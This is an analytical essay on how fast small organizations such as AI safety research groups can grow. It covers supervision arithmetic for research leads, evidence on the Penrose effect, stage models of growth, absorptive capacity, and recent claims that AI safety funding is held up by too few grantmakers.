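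Whether hiring slowly is worthwhile depends on how the time it takes from an organization's leads varies with the number of people hired in a year. Suppose an organization wants twelve more researchers and hires *H* of them in a year. The table compares three possible relationships between *H* and the leads' time, using made-up numbers.

| Lead-years needed to hire *H* people in a year | Twelve hires in one year | Four hires a year for three years |
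|---|---|---|
| 0.0625*H*² | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.25*H* | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 + 0.25*H* | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The first row follows Uzawa's assumption, and hiring everyone at once takes three times as much of the leads' time as hiring slowly. This could happen if newcomers slow one another down, or if so many arrive together that no experienced person is free to help them. The second row uses the extra teaching time assumed for the invented organization. Hiring slowly doesn't reduce the total, although the leads may not have three lead-years to spare in a single year. In the third row, each round of hiring requires a fixed amount of work, such as writing a test and running a training week, so hiring in one batch takes less time in total.

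Daniel Hamermesh found evidence for fixed costs in *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs* (1989), a study of seven factories owned by one American manufacturer. Each factory tended to keep its workforce steady through small changes in demand and then adjust it in a jump. When Hamermesh combined the factories' data, the adjustment looked gradual. Industry-wide data can therefore make it look as if firms are growing slowly to save money when no individual firm is doing so.

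### How fast the invented organization can hire

In the invented organization, each settled researcher takes up 0.15 of a lead's year and each newcomer takes up 0.40. If the four leads do nothing but supervise *R* researchers and their newcomers, the number they can add in a year is

(4 − 0.15*R*)/0.40

The fractions of a person in the next table make the pattern easier to see.

| Year | Researchers at the start | Lead-years to spare | Hires | Growth in researchers |
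|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 1.60 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 2 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 3 | 22.5 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 7% |
| 4 | 24.1 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 4% |
| 5 | 25.0 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 2% |

The number of researchers approaches the earlier size limit of 26.7, and each year's hiring closes three eighths of the remaining gap. If the organization hires only whole people, it stops at 25, because a newcomer needs 0.40 of a year of supervision and the leads have only 0.25 left. That would be enough to supervise a twenty-sixth researcher who had already settled in.

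If newcomers need less help than assumed above, the organization can hire faster, but its size still approaches 26.7. Suppose the 0.25 of a year for teaching covers all the help a newcomer gets in their first year, and ordinary supervision starts in their second. The divisor in the formula becomes 0.25, and the organization can hire 6.4 people in the first year, 2.6 in the second and 1.0 in the third.

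This slowdown only partly resembles the one Penrose described. As she predicted, each newcomer frees up 0.25 of a lead's year after settling in. But each still takes up 0.15 of a lead's time every year, and in this version the leads never gain a colleague who can share the supervising. The limit can recede only if some of the researchers become leads.

### What one more lead changes

If one researcher became a lead at the end of year 2, the organization would have 5 leads and 21.5 researchers. It could hire 4.4 people in year 3 instead of 1.6. The promotion adds a full lead-year and frees the 0.15 lead-years that the new lead used to need from someone else.

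Researchers usually need help to become leads. Suppose the existing leads have to spend half a lead-year preparing each new one, on top of ordinary supervision. If they prepare one in year 1, they have 1.1 lead-years left for newcomers and can hire 2.75 people instead of 4. The organization then ends the year with 22.75 people instead of 24. In year 2, the five leads can take on 5.8 people, whereas four could take on only 2.5, so the organization ends that year with 28.6 people instead of 26.5.

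An organization that keeps preparing leads can grow indefinitely. To grow by a fraction *g* while keeping one lead for every four researchers, the 20 people need 20*g* hires and 4*g* new leads. This takes 0.40 × 20*g* + 0.5 × 4*g* = 10*g* lead-years. The leads have 1.6 lead-years to spare, so *g* is 0.16, or 16% a year. That means 3.2 hires in the first year, fewer than the 4 it could make without preparing new leads. But because the number of leads grows with the organization, it can keep growing by 16% a year and would reach 42 people after five years, compared with about 30 if nobody became a lead.

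This 16% is a rate limit in Penrose's sense, and it depends heavily on how much time the leads have. If each keeps a quarter of the year for research, they have only 0.6 lead-years to spare and the limit falls to 6%, so the organization would take twelve years to double instead of under five. Losing leads also slows growth. If one of the original four left at the end of the first year and the organization replaced them from within, it could grow by only 7% that year.

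Hiring leads from other organizations avoids the half-year of preparation, but Penrose's objection still applies. Someone who has run a research team elsewhere still has to learn what this group knows and whose estimates of completion dates to trust. Suppose the new lead spends half the first year learning and takes up half a year of colleagues' time. The organization then gains no net supervision until the second year.

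### Firms that grew quickly and then slowed

Researchers usually test for the Penrose effect by comparing a firm's growth in successive periods. Tan and Mahoney (2005), in *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, studied Japanese multinationals that had entered American industries. Rapid expansion was followed by slower growth in industries with high globalization, high unionization, or a lot of tacit knowledge (knowledge that is hard to write down).

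The result for tacit knowledge is the most informative of these because it follows directly from Penrose's argument. If a firm could put its methods in a manual, newcomers would need less time with experienced managers and fast growth would do less harm. But industries with different levels of tacit knowledge also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

Two much larger studies measured growth by hiring (organic growth) separately from growth by acquisition. *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues, 2011) used records of 11,525 Swedish firms between 1987 and 1996. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019. The Dutch firms typically had about 13 employees, compared with 42 for the Swedish firms, so they are closer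 in size to an AI safety nonprofit.

Both studies found that growth slowed after a fast year. The Swedish coefficient was −0.096, so if a firm grew 10 percentage points faster than usual in one year, it grew about 1 point slower in the next. The Dutch coefficient was −0.440, so the same increase was followed by growth more than 4 points slower. The Dutch estimate stayed between −0.38 and −0.47 when Lucini-Paioni and colleagues left out holding companies, classified industries differently, or controlled for local conditions and the decision to make acquisitions. They conclude that the Penrose effect is a remarkably robust constraint.

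### A bias in short records

The Dutch study used a fixed-effects regression, which compares each firm with its own average. This sensibly allows for some firms always growing faster than others, but it causes a problem when the records cover only a few years.

If a firm decided how many people to hire by rolling dice, one year's growth would have no effect on the next. Such a firm might grow by 20%, 0%, 0% and 0% over four years, an average of 5%. The first year is 15 points above the average and the second is 5 points below. The second year is below average only because the first year raised the average, but it looks as though fast growth slowed the firm down. Over twenty years, the same fast year would have raised the average by only 1 point.

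The economist Stephen Nickell calculated the size of this bias in 1981. In the simplest regression of this kind, if past growth has no effect, the estimated coefficient is about −1/*T* instead of zero, where *T* is the number of yearly observations per firm. The next table compares this figure with the results.

| Firms | Observations per firm | Reported coefficient | −1/*T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 8.9 | −0.096 | −0.11 |
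| All Dutch | 4.2 | −0.440 | −0.24 |
| Dutch, high-growth | 7.1 | −0.406 | −0.14 |
| Dutch, other | 3.7 | −0.498 | −0.27 |
| Dutch, larger | 5.8 | −0.299 | −0.17 |
| Dutch, smaller | 2.8 | −0.498 | −0.35 |
| Dutch, older | 4.8 | −0.434 | −0.21 |
| Dutch, younger | 2.8 | −0.539 | −0.36 |

If the Swedish study used the same type of regression, its result is about what one would expect if past growth had no effect. The Dutch coefficients are all larger than the simple formula predicts, so the bias may not fully explain them. But in each pair of Dutch groups, the coefficient is larger for the firms with fewer observations, which is the pattern the bias would produce. Small and young firms may also have fewer experienced managers to spare, which could produce the same pattern.

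The article on the Dutch firms doesn't discuss this bias. Subtracting −0.24 from −0.440 wouldn't give a reliable answer, because the regression also controls for each firm's previous size, which changes the bias. It would be better to use a method that avoids the bias.

Lockett and colleagues' 2007 paper on the Swedish data used instrumental variables, a technique that can avoid it. Across the 6,433 firms that had grown over the decade, the coefficient was −0.634, with a standard error of 0.420. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.46 to +0.19, which includes zero.

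They did find a clear effect, of −0.701, when they looked only at years in which a firm was growing. They argued that this restriction was justified because Penrose's theory is about growing firms. However, growth is also the outcome the regression is meant to explain, and selecting years by the outcome can distort the result. In the remaining years, the coefficient was close to zero.

The rule for choosing firms may also distort the results of both large studies. Each included a surviving firm only if it had at least 20 employees in the final year. A surviving firm that started with 15 therefore appears only if it grew, and if it didn't grow early, it must have grown late. This could make early growth seem to reduce later growth even if managers had plenty of time.

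### Other reasons why growth slows

Even an unbiased negative coefficient would be hard to interpret, because adjustment costs don't necessarily produce one. If hiring quickly is disproportionately expensive, a sensible firm spreads an expansion over several years, so one year of growth tends to follow another. A negative coefficient instead suggests that firms grow in bursts and then pause. Lockett and colleagues cite the economist Paul Geroski, who concluded that the evidence on corporate growth shows few signs of adjustment costs.

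A firm's growth can also slow after a fast year because that year was exceptional. Suppose a company wins a one-off contract, takes on ten temporary staff in the autumn and lets them go in the spring. Its growth jumps and then falls, even though no manager was short of time. If a firm's size only fluctuated randomly around a constant level, the correlation between one year's growth and the next would be −0.5.

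The Dutch regression should remove some of this effect because it controls for previous size. In that regression, firms 10% above their usual size grew about 4 points more slowly the following year. But the short records also bias that estimate, so it is hard to tell how well the control works.

Growth may also slow because firms run out of good opportunities. A bakery that opens its first three shops in the busiest streets has to put the fourth somewhere quieter, however capable its managers are. Lockett and colleagues thought this was arguably more important than the cost of training managers. In their view, firms search close to what they already do, use up the easy opportunities and then struggle to look further away. The regression can't distinguish this from a shortage of managers, because both slow growth.

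The timing of the effect gives some evidence on whether it comes from a managerial limit or exhausted opportunities. When Lucini-Paioni and colleagues included four years of past growth, the coefficients were −0.466 for the previous year and −0.130, −0.092 and −0.051 for the three years before that. They see this as support for Penrose. Yet if people hired three or four years ago have become experienced managers, that earlier growth should now make hiring easier. A lasting negative effect seems to fit exhausted opportunities better than a temporary managerial limit, though the bias from short records probably affects these figures too.

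These studies measured how many people firms employed, not how managers spent their time or whether firms that kept growing quickly became less efficient, as Penrose predicted. They therefore provide reasonably good evidence that firms often grow more slowly after a fast year, at least in the Netherlands, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of experienced managers is the reason. The case for a managerial limit in a small research group rests more on arithmetic about how much time its leads have.

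### Buying a team that already works together

Acquiring another firm brings in managers who already know one another, which ought to ease Penrose's limit. Penrose recognized that acquisitions could supply knowledge a firm lacked, but she pointed out that combining the two firms' policies, accounts and personnel departments takes up the time of managers who would otherwise be planning growth.

Lockett and colleagues argued that an acquisition would slow hiring only if the buyer had no managers to spare and the acquired firm brought none with it. In their Swedish data, firms that had made acquisitions went on to hire faster. The Dutch data initially showed the opposite. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues calculated that a 10-point increase in growth by acquisition raised later organic growth by 0.84 points in Sweden but lowered it by 0.09 points in the Netherlands.

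In the Dutch data, acquisitions made two, three and four years earlier were all associated with faster hiring, and together they added about 0.21 points for the same 10-point increase. Profits showed no benefit until the fourth year. The initial slowdown is less certain than the later gain. It shrinks as the regression includes more past years, and in the four-year version, which covers only the firms with longer records, it is too small to distinguish from zero.

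Small firms seem to have the most trouble absorbing acquisitions. In the year after an acquisition, the coefficient was −0.114 for firms with fewer than about 11 employees and −0.010 for larger ones. This fits Penrose's account, because a small firm may have only one or two people who can manage the integration. The difference by size may also help explain why the Swedish firms, which were larger, appeared to benefit sooner.

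Lucini-Paioni and colleagues also concluded that the best acquisitions were in moderately related industries, where the buyer learns something new but still understands what it has bought. The estimates for these acquisitions were higher than for closely related or unrelated ones, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. They also measured relatedness by how much two industries traded, which is weak evidence of whether their employees know similar things.

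Acquisitions are rare, so the firms that make them may be unusual. Only about 2% of the yearly Dutch observations included an acquisition, and in 89% of those the firm was also growing organically, compared with 62% of the rest. A firm with a promising new product might buy a competitor and later hire more staff because of the product, even if the acquisition contributed nothing.

For nonprofits, the nearest equivalent is a merger. Suppose the invented organization, which could hire 4 researchers a year, merges with a group of 2 leads and 8 researchers that could hire 2. The merged organization has 6 leads and 24 researchers, and its leads have 2.4 lead-years to spare, enough for the same 6 hires. If combining the two groups takes a fifth of each lead's first year, that uses half of the spare time and leaves enough for only 3 hires.

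The merger might still help later if the leads complement one another. An organization with one overloaded interpretability lead would gain a lot from merging with a group that had two more. If both groups' leads knew the same things, the merged organization could take on no more newcomers than the two groups could in total before merging.

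## Stage models of growth and the crises they predict

In Penrose's theory, the limit on growth eases gradually as newcomers become experienced managers. Stage models describe a less even process, in which one way of running a company works for several years and then stops working, and the company has to reorganize before it can grow again.

### Greiner's phases

The management researcher Larry Greiner published the best-known stage model in 1972, in *Evolution and Revolution as Organizations Grow* (reprinted in 1994). He called periods of steady growth evolution and the upheavals between them revolution. He thought companies that survived an upheaval usually grew steadily for four to eight years before the next one, or for less time in a fast-growing industry.

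| Phase | What drives growth | Crisis that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Creativity | Founders who make and sell a new product | Leadership |
| 2. Direction | A strong manager, budgets and specialized jobs | Autonomy |
| 3. Delegation | Local managers who make their own decisions | Control |
| 4. Coordination | Formal planning and review by headquarters | Red tape |
| 5. Collaboration | Teams drawn from several departments | Unknown in 1972 |

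A company that makes bicycle lamps might start with its founders and a few employees sharing a room, talking all day and changing the lamp when customers complain. As the company grows, news no longer reaches everyone, newcomers care less about lamps than the founders do, and somebody has to control costs. The founders dislike managing and quarrel over it. They get past this leadership crisis by finding a capable manager they can all accept.

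The new manager sets budgets and makes most of the decisions. This works until the sales staff abroad know their market better than headquarters does but still need permission to change a price. Some of them leave. The company resolves this autonomy crisis by letting regional managers decide for themselves, but a few years later three regions are selling lamps with incompatible batteries. Headquarters regains control by introducing plans, reviews and staff to run them, until getting a new lamp approved takes longer than designing it.

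In Greiner's model, each solution causes the next problem, so a company can't go back to an earlier solution. A company in an autonomy crisis has to delegate, and stricter direction from the top won't restore growth.

In 1972, Greiner guessed that the fifth phase would end when intense teamwork exhausted employees. In a commentary added when *Harvard Business Review* reprinted the article in 1998, he instead expected the crisis to come when a company ran out of ways to grow from within, and suggested a sixth phase in which companies grow through alliances and other outside arrangements. He also acknowledged that the model was mainly about industrial and consumer goods companies. He gave consultancies, law firms and similar businesses a different sequence, in which the partners first argue about whether to stay together and later about who should own the firm. A research group probably has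 more in common with a consultancy than with a manufacturer, so even by Greiner's own account, his original list of crises may be the wrong one for it.

### The founder who has to delegate

Churchill and Lewis adapted the idea to small firms in *The Five Stages of Small Business Growth* (1983). Their stages are existence (finding customers), survival (covering costs), success, take-off (growing rapidly) and resource maturity (operating as a large company with professional managers). At the success stage, the owner can either expand or keep the business steady and do something else with their time. Some firms they studied had stayed about the same size for 5 to 80 years, so Churchill and Lewis rejected the assumption that a company must grow or fail.

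Churchill and Lewis paid particular attention to the founder's ability to delegate. It hardly matters at the start, when there is almost nobody to delegate to and the business depends on the founder's own work. By the take-off stage, it is crucial, and the founder's own skill at the work matters much less. Churchill and Lewis blamed the failure of many growing businesses on founders who could not stop doing the work themselves. They also warned against abdication, where the founder hands over work and stops paying attention to it. A founder who delegates still checks performance and accepts that people will make some mistakes.

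The evidence for Churchill and Lewis's model is thin. They sent a questionnaire to 110 owners and managers of successful small companies, with no failed companies included, and received 83 replies. The respondents were taking part in a management programme and had already read Greiner's article when they were asked which stages their companies had passed through. They might not have described their history in stages otherwise. Churchill and Lewis then revised their model to fit the replies and checked it against the same replies.

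### From five people to fifty

Neither model gives the number of employees at which a company changes stage, but supervision time allows a rough estimate. If each person takes up 0.15 of the founder's year, as in the invented organization, the founder of a research group can supervise at most six people, so the first transition has to come before the group grows beyond seven, including the founder.

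In a group of five, the founder can read every result and discuss it the same afternoon. The group writes down few procedures because everyone was there when it agreed on them. To grow beyond seven, the founder appoints research leads, each with four researchers, and supervises only the leads. Researchers who used to ask the founder now ask someone else, who may give a different answer.

The group therefore needs written rules on, for example, how to record an experiment, who checks a result before publication and who can approve spending on computing. It might also hire an operations manager to take over payroll and grant reports. This role is the nearest equivalent to the business manager in Greiner's second phase, although the founder of a research group usually keeps control of the research.

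On the same assumptions, the founder can supervise six leads, for a total of 31 people (the founder, 6 leads and 24 researchers). The leads may become frustrated well before the group reaches that size if the founder still approves every project. To delegate, the founder could give each lead a budget and let them choose their own questions, then follow progress through regular reports.

Beyond 31 people, the group also needs managers between the founder and the leads. At 50, it might have a founder, 2 managers, 9 leads and 38 researchers. The extra layer may harm creative work. Saerom Lee, in *The Myth of the Flat Start-up* (2022), found that video game start-ups with more layers of management did better commercially but worse creatively. Founders choose how many layers to have, though, and those who care most about sales may hire more managers.

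These thresholds are much lower if the founder has other work. A founder who spends half the year raising money and recruiting can supervise only three people, so the transitions come at 4 and 16 people instead of 7 and 31. Florida International University's advice for small businesses covers the difficulty of delegating in its section on companies with 20 to 34 employees. That range is plausible, but a group whose founder is busy elsewhere could have the same problem at less than half that size.

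### Whether companies follow a sequence

*A terminal assessment of stages theory* (Levie and Lichtenstein, 2010) examined 104 stage models published between 1962 and 2006. Fifty of them were meant to apply to any company. Most of these had three, four or five stages, but some had as many as eleven, and later models were no closer to agreement than earlier ones. The fifty models also described the stages differently.

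Two models can divide the same growth process into different numbers of stages without disagreeing about what happens, so disagreement about the number is weaker evidence against them than it looks. Their disagreement about causes is more serious. Greiner thought crises came mainly from a company's own past decisions, while other writers thought the market forced companies to change. If the market is responsible, a company in a stable market might grow for decades without a crisis.

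Many of the models also rest on an analogy with living things, which develop in a fixed order. Levie and Lichtenstein found that Lippitt and Schmidt, who published one influential model in 1967, quoted the writer John W. Gardner comparing organizations to people and plants but left out his warning that an organization's cycle "isn't even approximately predictable".

Studies that compare the models with companies' histories provide better evidence, and most of those that Levie and Lichtenstein review count against a fixed order:

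- Miller and Friesen (1984) traced the histories of 36 firms. They found long calm periods broken by sudden reorganizations, as Greiner described, but the forms that the firms adopted came in no set order.
- Tushman, Newman and Romanelli (1986) built on Greiner's model using companies that made minicomputers, cement and glass, as well as airlines. Most of the successful ones had transformed themselves during crises, but not in Greiner's order or any other common order.
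- Garnsey, Stam and Heffernan (2006) examined the growth of 93 high-tech ventures over ten years. Fewer than a third followed a path that resembled a life cycle.

Drazin and Kazanjian (1990) later got a better fit from Miller and Friesen's data by using fewer stages, but their result depended on how they counted firms that had stayed in the same stage.

Churchill tested his own model in 1994 with Eggers and Leahy. Every founder in the study could place their company in one of five stages, but nearly 40% of the companies had not followed the predicted path. The researchers concluded that "stages of growth" was no longer an appropriate term. The other 60% are only modest support for the model, because part of the order is true by definition, such as a company having to exist before it can take off.

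Stage models have shown little sign of a revival since then. Mosca, Gianecchini and Campagnolo (2021), in *Organizational life cycle models*, searched for original models published between 2006 and 2020 that described how a company's structure changes, and found none. After reviewing five older models, they argued that companies can take unpredictable paths and that several different structures may work equally well. Their paper is a review, however, and nobody seems to have published a large test of Greiner's sequence since 2020.

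Research on nonprofits is even thinner, and Levie and Lichtenstein left them out of their review. *Founders, leaders, and organizational life cycles* proposes six stages and illustrates them with a single nonprofit, whose founder gradually lost the drive to stay competitive. Susan Kenny Stevens, a consultant, described seven stages in *Nonprofit Lifecycles* (2001), including decline and turnaround. A single case or a consultant's experience can suggest what might go wrong in a nonprofit, but can't show that most nonprofits have the same problems in the same order.

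### Recurring problems in no set order

Phelps, Adams and Bessant proposed an alternative to stage models in *Life Cycles of Growing Organizations* (2007). They argued that growing firms meet "tipping points", such as managing people, setting up formal systems, obtaining finance and entering new markets. A firm can meet these in any order, and may meet the same one more than once. Whether it gets past a tipping point depends on how well it can find and use the knowledge it needs.

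This fits the evidence better. It also fits a research group that spends its second year arguing over who approves publications and only finds in its fifth that nobody is keeping proper accounts. But the theory is harder to refute, because it doesn't predict which problem comes next. Levie and Lichtenstein's replacement, the dynamic states approach, has a similar weakness. It still holds that a business operates in a recognizable way for a time, but it drops the fixed number of stages and the built-in programme of development.

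### What would count as a failed prediction

Greiner's model is easy to fit to almost any history. A company that collapses can be described as having failed to resolve its crisis, and one that stops growing as stuck in a phase. If a company grows without trouble, it may be in a calm period, or easy profits may have delayed the crisis, which Greiner allowed for. An investigator therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a crisis, for example several senior people resigning within six months or a founder giving up control.

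The model would then fail if many companies grew from 5 people to several hundred without any such event, or if crises were just as common in companies that stayed the same size. It would also fail if companies often ended an autonomy crisis by becoming more directive and then went on growing, because Greiner said this wouldn't work.

The order of the crises is a useful test only if a study covers enough of them. Four crises can occur in 24 orders, so if the order were random, about 4% of companies would match Greiner's sequence. With only the first two crises, half would match. A study of organizations growing from 5 people to 50 would therefore need a large sample to test the order. It would also have to follow them as they grew, because founders tend to remember events as more orderly than they were.

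The existing studies followed companies over time or reconstructed their histories, but they mostly examined size, structure or strategy. They provide little evidence about whether the founder was still supervising everyone or the leads resented asking permission. Levie and Lichtenstein's review is therefore strong evidence against a universal sequence of stages, but it leaves open whether most founders have trouble delegating at some point. All five models that Mosca and colleagues reviewed predict that a founder can't manage growth alone, and the arithmetic of supervision is a good reason to believe it.

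### Stage models as checklists

People who still use stage models often defend them as practical tools. Churchill and Lewis wanted theirs to help owners assess their current problems and prepare for later ones. Mind Tools, a management training firm, prefers to call Greiner's crises "transitions", arguing that a company that plans ahead need not panic. It offers leaders a checklist for preparing. A checklist can be useful even if its items come up in a different order each time.

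This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up the claim that made the models distinctive. It also needs its own evidence, such as a comparison between companies that used the checklist and similar ones that didn't. Greiner hoped readers would find his model "obvious and natural", and called that reaction a useful test of its validity. It is a poor test, because people also recognize themselves in descriptions general enough to fit almost anyone, such as horoscopes.

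A checklist probably works better if it covers each part of an organization separately. Churchill and Lewis described a company that had plenty of cash and was ready to expand, but its owner was still trying to supervise everybody. Assigning the whole company to one stage would hide the problem. A director could ask who waits for her approval, which procedures exist only in her head, and who would run the group if she were ill for two months.

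Treating the stages as a timetable could do harm, because formal systems take time to run and can be hard to remove. One of the opening examples in Greiner's article is a small research company that adopted a structure too complicated for its age and size. It floundered in bureaucracy for several years until a larger company bought it.

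## Absorptive capacity, from firms' learning to funders' budgets

A research group also depends on work done elsewhere, and it can use that work only if its members know enough to understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They had introduced the idea a year earlier in *Innovation and Learning*. Funders of AI safety research mean something else when they ask how much money the field can absorb, and advice based on one meaning can be wrong for the other.

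### Why learning requires knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal started from a finding in psychology that people remember new things by connecting them to what they already know. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning LISP as their first language. The earlier knowledge has to be fairly deep, because a brief introduction gives people too little to build on. It also has to be varied, because nobody can tell which outside discovery will be useful.

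A firm with knowledgeable employees must also put what they learn to use. If a chemist reads about a better catalyst, the firm gains nothing until the factory changes its process. Many firms rely on gatekeepers, who follow outside work and explain it to their colleagues, but the colleagues must know enough to understand them. In a fast-changing field, a single gatekeeper may not know who in the firm could use a discovery, so Cohen and Levinthal thought firms in such fields should have many people in contact with the outside.

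People who work closely together develop a shared vocabulary, which helps them talk to one another but can cut them off from everyone else. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study by Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen in which project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had been together. The shared experience that Penrose valued in managers can therefore also isolate them from people outside the group.

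Cohen and Levinthal, like Penrose, thought newcomers' lack of firm-specific knowledge was an obstacle, so they doubted that a firm could quickly buy absorptive capacity by hiring experts or acquiring another company.

### How a firm can fall permanently behind

Suppose a company makes mechanical calculators and does no research on electronics. When the first electronic components appear, nobody there can judge how good they will become, so the company sees no reason to hire electronics engineers. Five years later the opportunity is obvious, but catching up means learning five years of other people's work. The company may reasonably decide that this costs too much.

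A firm that neglects a field finds it harder to notice that the field matters, and more expensive to enter once it notices. Cohen and Levinthal called this "lockout". Several calculator makers left the industry when it switched to electronics, although they may have had problems besides missing knowledge, such as factories that were useless for the new products.

### Testing the idea with research budgets

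In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's own research produces knowledge directly and also helps it use knowledge from outside. The model is roughly

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θR* + *T*)

Here *z* is the firm's new technical knowledge, *M* its own research, *R* its rivals' research, *θ* the share of their research that leaks out, and *T* what universities and other outside sources produce. Absorptive capacity is *γ*, the share of available outside knowledge that the firm can use, and it rises with *M*.

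Suppose 100 units of outside knowledge are available, and a firm that does 10 units of research can use 10% of them. It gains 20 units in total. If doubling its research to 20 units lets it use 18%, it gains 38. The extra 10 units of research add 18 units of knowledge, 8 of them from outside the firm. If anybody could use outside knowledge without training, the firm would get all 100 units either way, and the extra research would add only 10.

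Firms should therefore do more research when a lot of outside knowledge is available but hard to learn. To test this, Cohen and Levinthal compared research spending in 1,719 business units of 318 American firms with a survey of laboratory managers. The managers had rated how relevant eleven scientific fields were to their industry on a seven-point scale. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences such as physics were harder for firms to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because applied research is closer to what firms need.

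Business units spent an extra 0.19% of their sales on research where managers rated a basic science one point more relevant, and 0.08% less where they rated an applied science one point more relevant. Computer science was an exception, because it was classed as applied but its result was closer to those for some of the basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that the field was advancing so fast that firms needed more staff to keep up. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

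They also looked at leaks of knowledge to rivals, which economists had usually expected to discourage research. In two of the four industry groups they examined separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more knowledge leaked. This makes sense if firms do research partly to learn from each other.

The test is indirect because it measures what firms spent rather than what they learned. Firms in industries that draw on basic science may have more profitable research to do, in which case they would spend more even if they ignored everyone else's work.

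### Later definitions

More than 10,000 publications cited the concept in its first twenty years, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*. In an influential 2002 revision, Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided absorptive capacity into acquiring outside knowledge, assimilating it, transforming it by combining it with existing knowledge, and exploiting it. The first two make up a firm's potential capacity, and the last two make up its realized capacity. A research group that discusses every new paper but never changes its own experiments has high potential capacity but little realized capacity.

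Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin objected in 2007 that this left out recognizing which knowledge is valuable, the ability that Cohen and Levinthal had listed first. They also argued that transformation is an alternative to assimilation and doesn't necessarily come after it. If a finding fits what a group already believes, its members can assimilate it, but if it contradicts those beliefs, they have to change how they think. Since people may go back and forth between the two, Todorova and Durisin doubted that anyone could separate potential from realized capacity neatly.

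In a 2006 review of 289 papers, Peter Lane, Balaji Koka and Seemantini Pathak found that most mentioned absorptive capacity only in passing, without using or testing Cohen and Levinthal's argument. Many studies that did use the concept measured it by research spending as a share of sales. A firm can score high on that measure by spending a lot on research, even if it learns little from outsiders.

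### How much aid a country can use

Development economists had been using the same phrase since at least the 1960s to ask how much aid a country could usefully spend. *Aid absorption*, a review published by the British government, quotes François Bourguignon and Mark Sundberg, who define absorptive capacity as the ability to use more aid without marked waste of public money or harmful side effects.

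Extra aid can become less useful for several reasons. A government might receive enough money to build 200 clinics when the country has enough trained nurses for only 50. Its few experienced officials may spend their time writing reports for donors. A large inflow of foreign money can also push up the currency, making the country's exports too expensive. *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity* (Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2007) lists short-term bottlenecks, disbursement problems and lost competitiveness among the main obstacles.

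Economists have tried to find the limit by comparing aid and economic growth across countries. A common method includes both aid (*A*, as a percentage of GDP) and its square in a regression:

growth = *aA* − *bA*² + other factors

If *a* and *b* are both positive, the contribution of aid rises until *A* reaches the turning point, *a*/(2*b*), and then falls. With made-up values of 0.2 for *a* and 0.004 for *b*, the turning point is 25% of GDP. Aid worth 10% of GDP adds 1.6 percentage points to annual growth, 20% adds 2.4, 25% adds 2.5 and 30% adds 2.4.

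The "limit" in this example depends on the definition. *Aid absorption* describes it as the point after which returns diminish, but in this equation they diminish from the first dollar. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, describes it as the point where extra aid has a negative effect, which is 25% of GDP here. A donor who could add 0.1 points of growth elsewhere with the same money would stop at 12.5%, even though more aid would still raise growth.

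Published estimates of the turning point range from roughly 15% to 45% of GDP, which is too wide to be much use to a donor. Few countries receive that much aid, so a few unusual ones can determine the estimate. Donors also send more money to countries in trouble, which can make large amounts of aid look ineffective. Some aid, such as food after an earthquake, isn't meant to raise growth.

*Does Foreign Aid Spur Recipient Countries' Growth?*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a better method. Donors reduce aid when a country's income passes a set threshold, and Sebastian Galiani and colleagues used these reductions to estimate aid's effect on growth. This addresses part of the problem, but the estimate covers only countries near the threshold, so it can't show where the turning point is for countries that receive far more aid.

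The claim that returns to aid diminish has more support than any particular turning point. *Measuring absorptive capacity constraints to foreign aid* (Feeny and de Silva, 2012) reports that many studies find diminishing returns. But diminishing returns don't imply that a given increase is too large. When the US government planned its $5 billion Millennium Challenge Account, some countries stood to receive $250 million to $300 million a year or more. Clemens and Radelet, in *The Millennium Challenge Account*, concluded from forty years of evidence that this amount was unlikely to overwhelm most of them.

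According to *The Absorptive Capacity Limit*, the limit on how much aid a country can use rises if its financial management improves or if donors demand less paperwork. Donors may therefore be partly responsible for a limit they attribute to the recipient.

### Claims that AI safety has more money than it can use

Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, have worried about a surplus before. In 2021 Benjamin Todd of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, far more than its organizations were spending. A large share of that was the fortune of people at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and many groups were soon short of money.

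The current discussion is partly about people who became rich from AI. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk 2025) pointed out in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that many Anthropic employees were influenced by effective altruism and might soon be able to sell their shares. He thought their donations could total billions of dollars, so other donors should give sooner, while their money would still make a big difference. He acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, and that the employees might have to wait a long time to sell or might prefer other causes.

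In 2026, several people with ties to Coefficient Giving argued that the field had too few people to direct the money. Julian Hazell, who had just left after two and a half years as a grantmaker there, wrote in March that he had regularly seen plausibly fundable proposals rejected or left waiting too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, also gave the estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide that appears in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. He said he had low confidence in the figure, which took him twenty minutes to produce.

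In May, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving who posts as lukeprog (2026), went further in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of this money was held up because there were only a tiny number of advisers. He said that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually sit in an account for another year.

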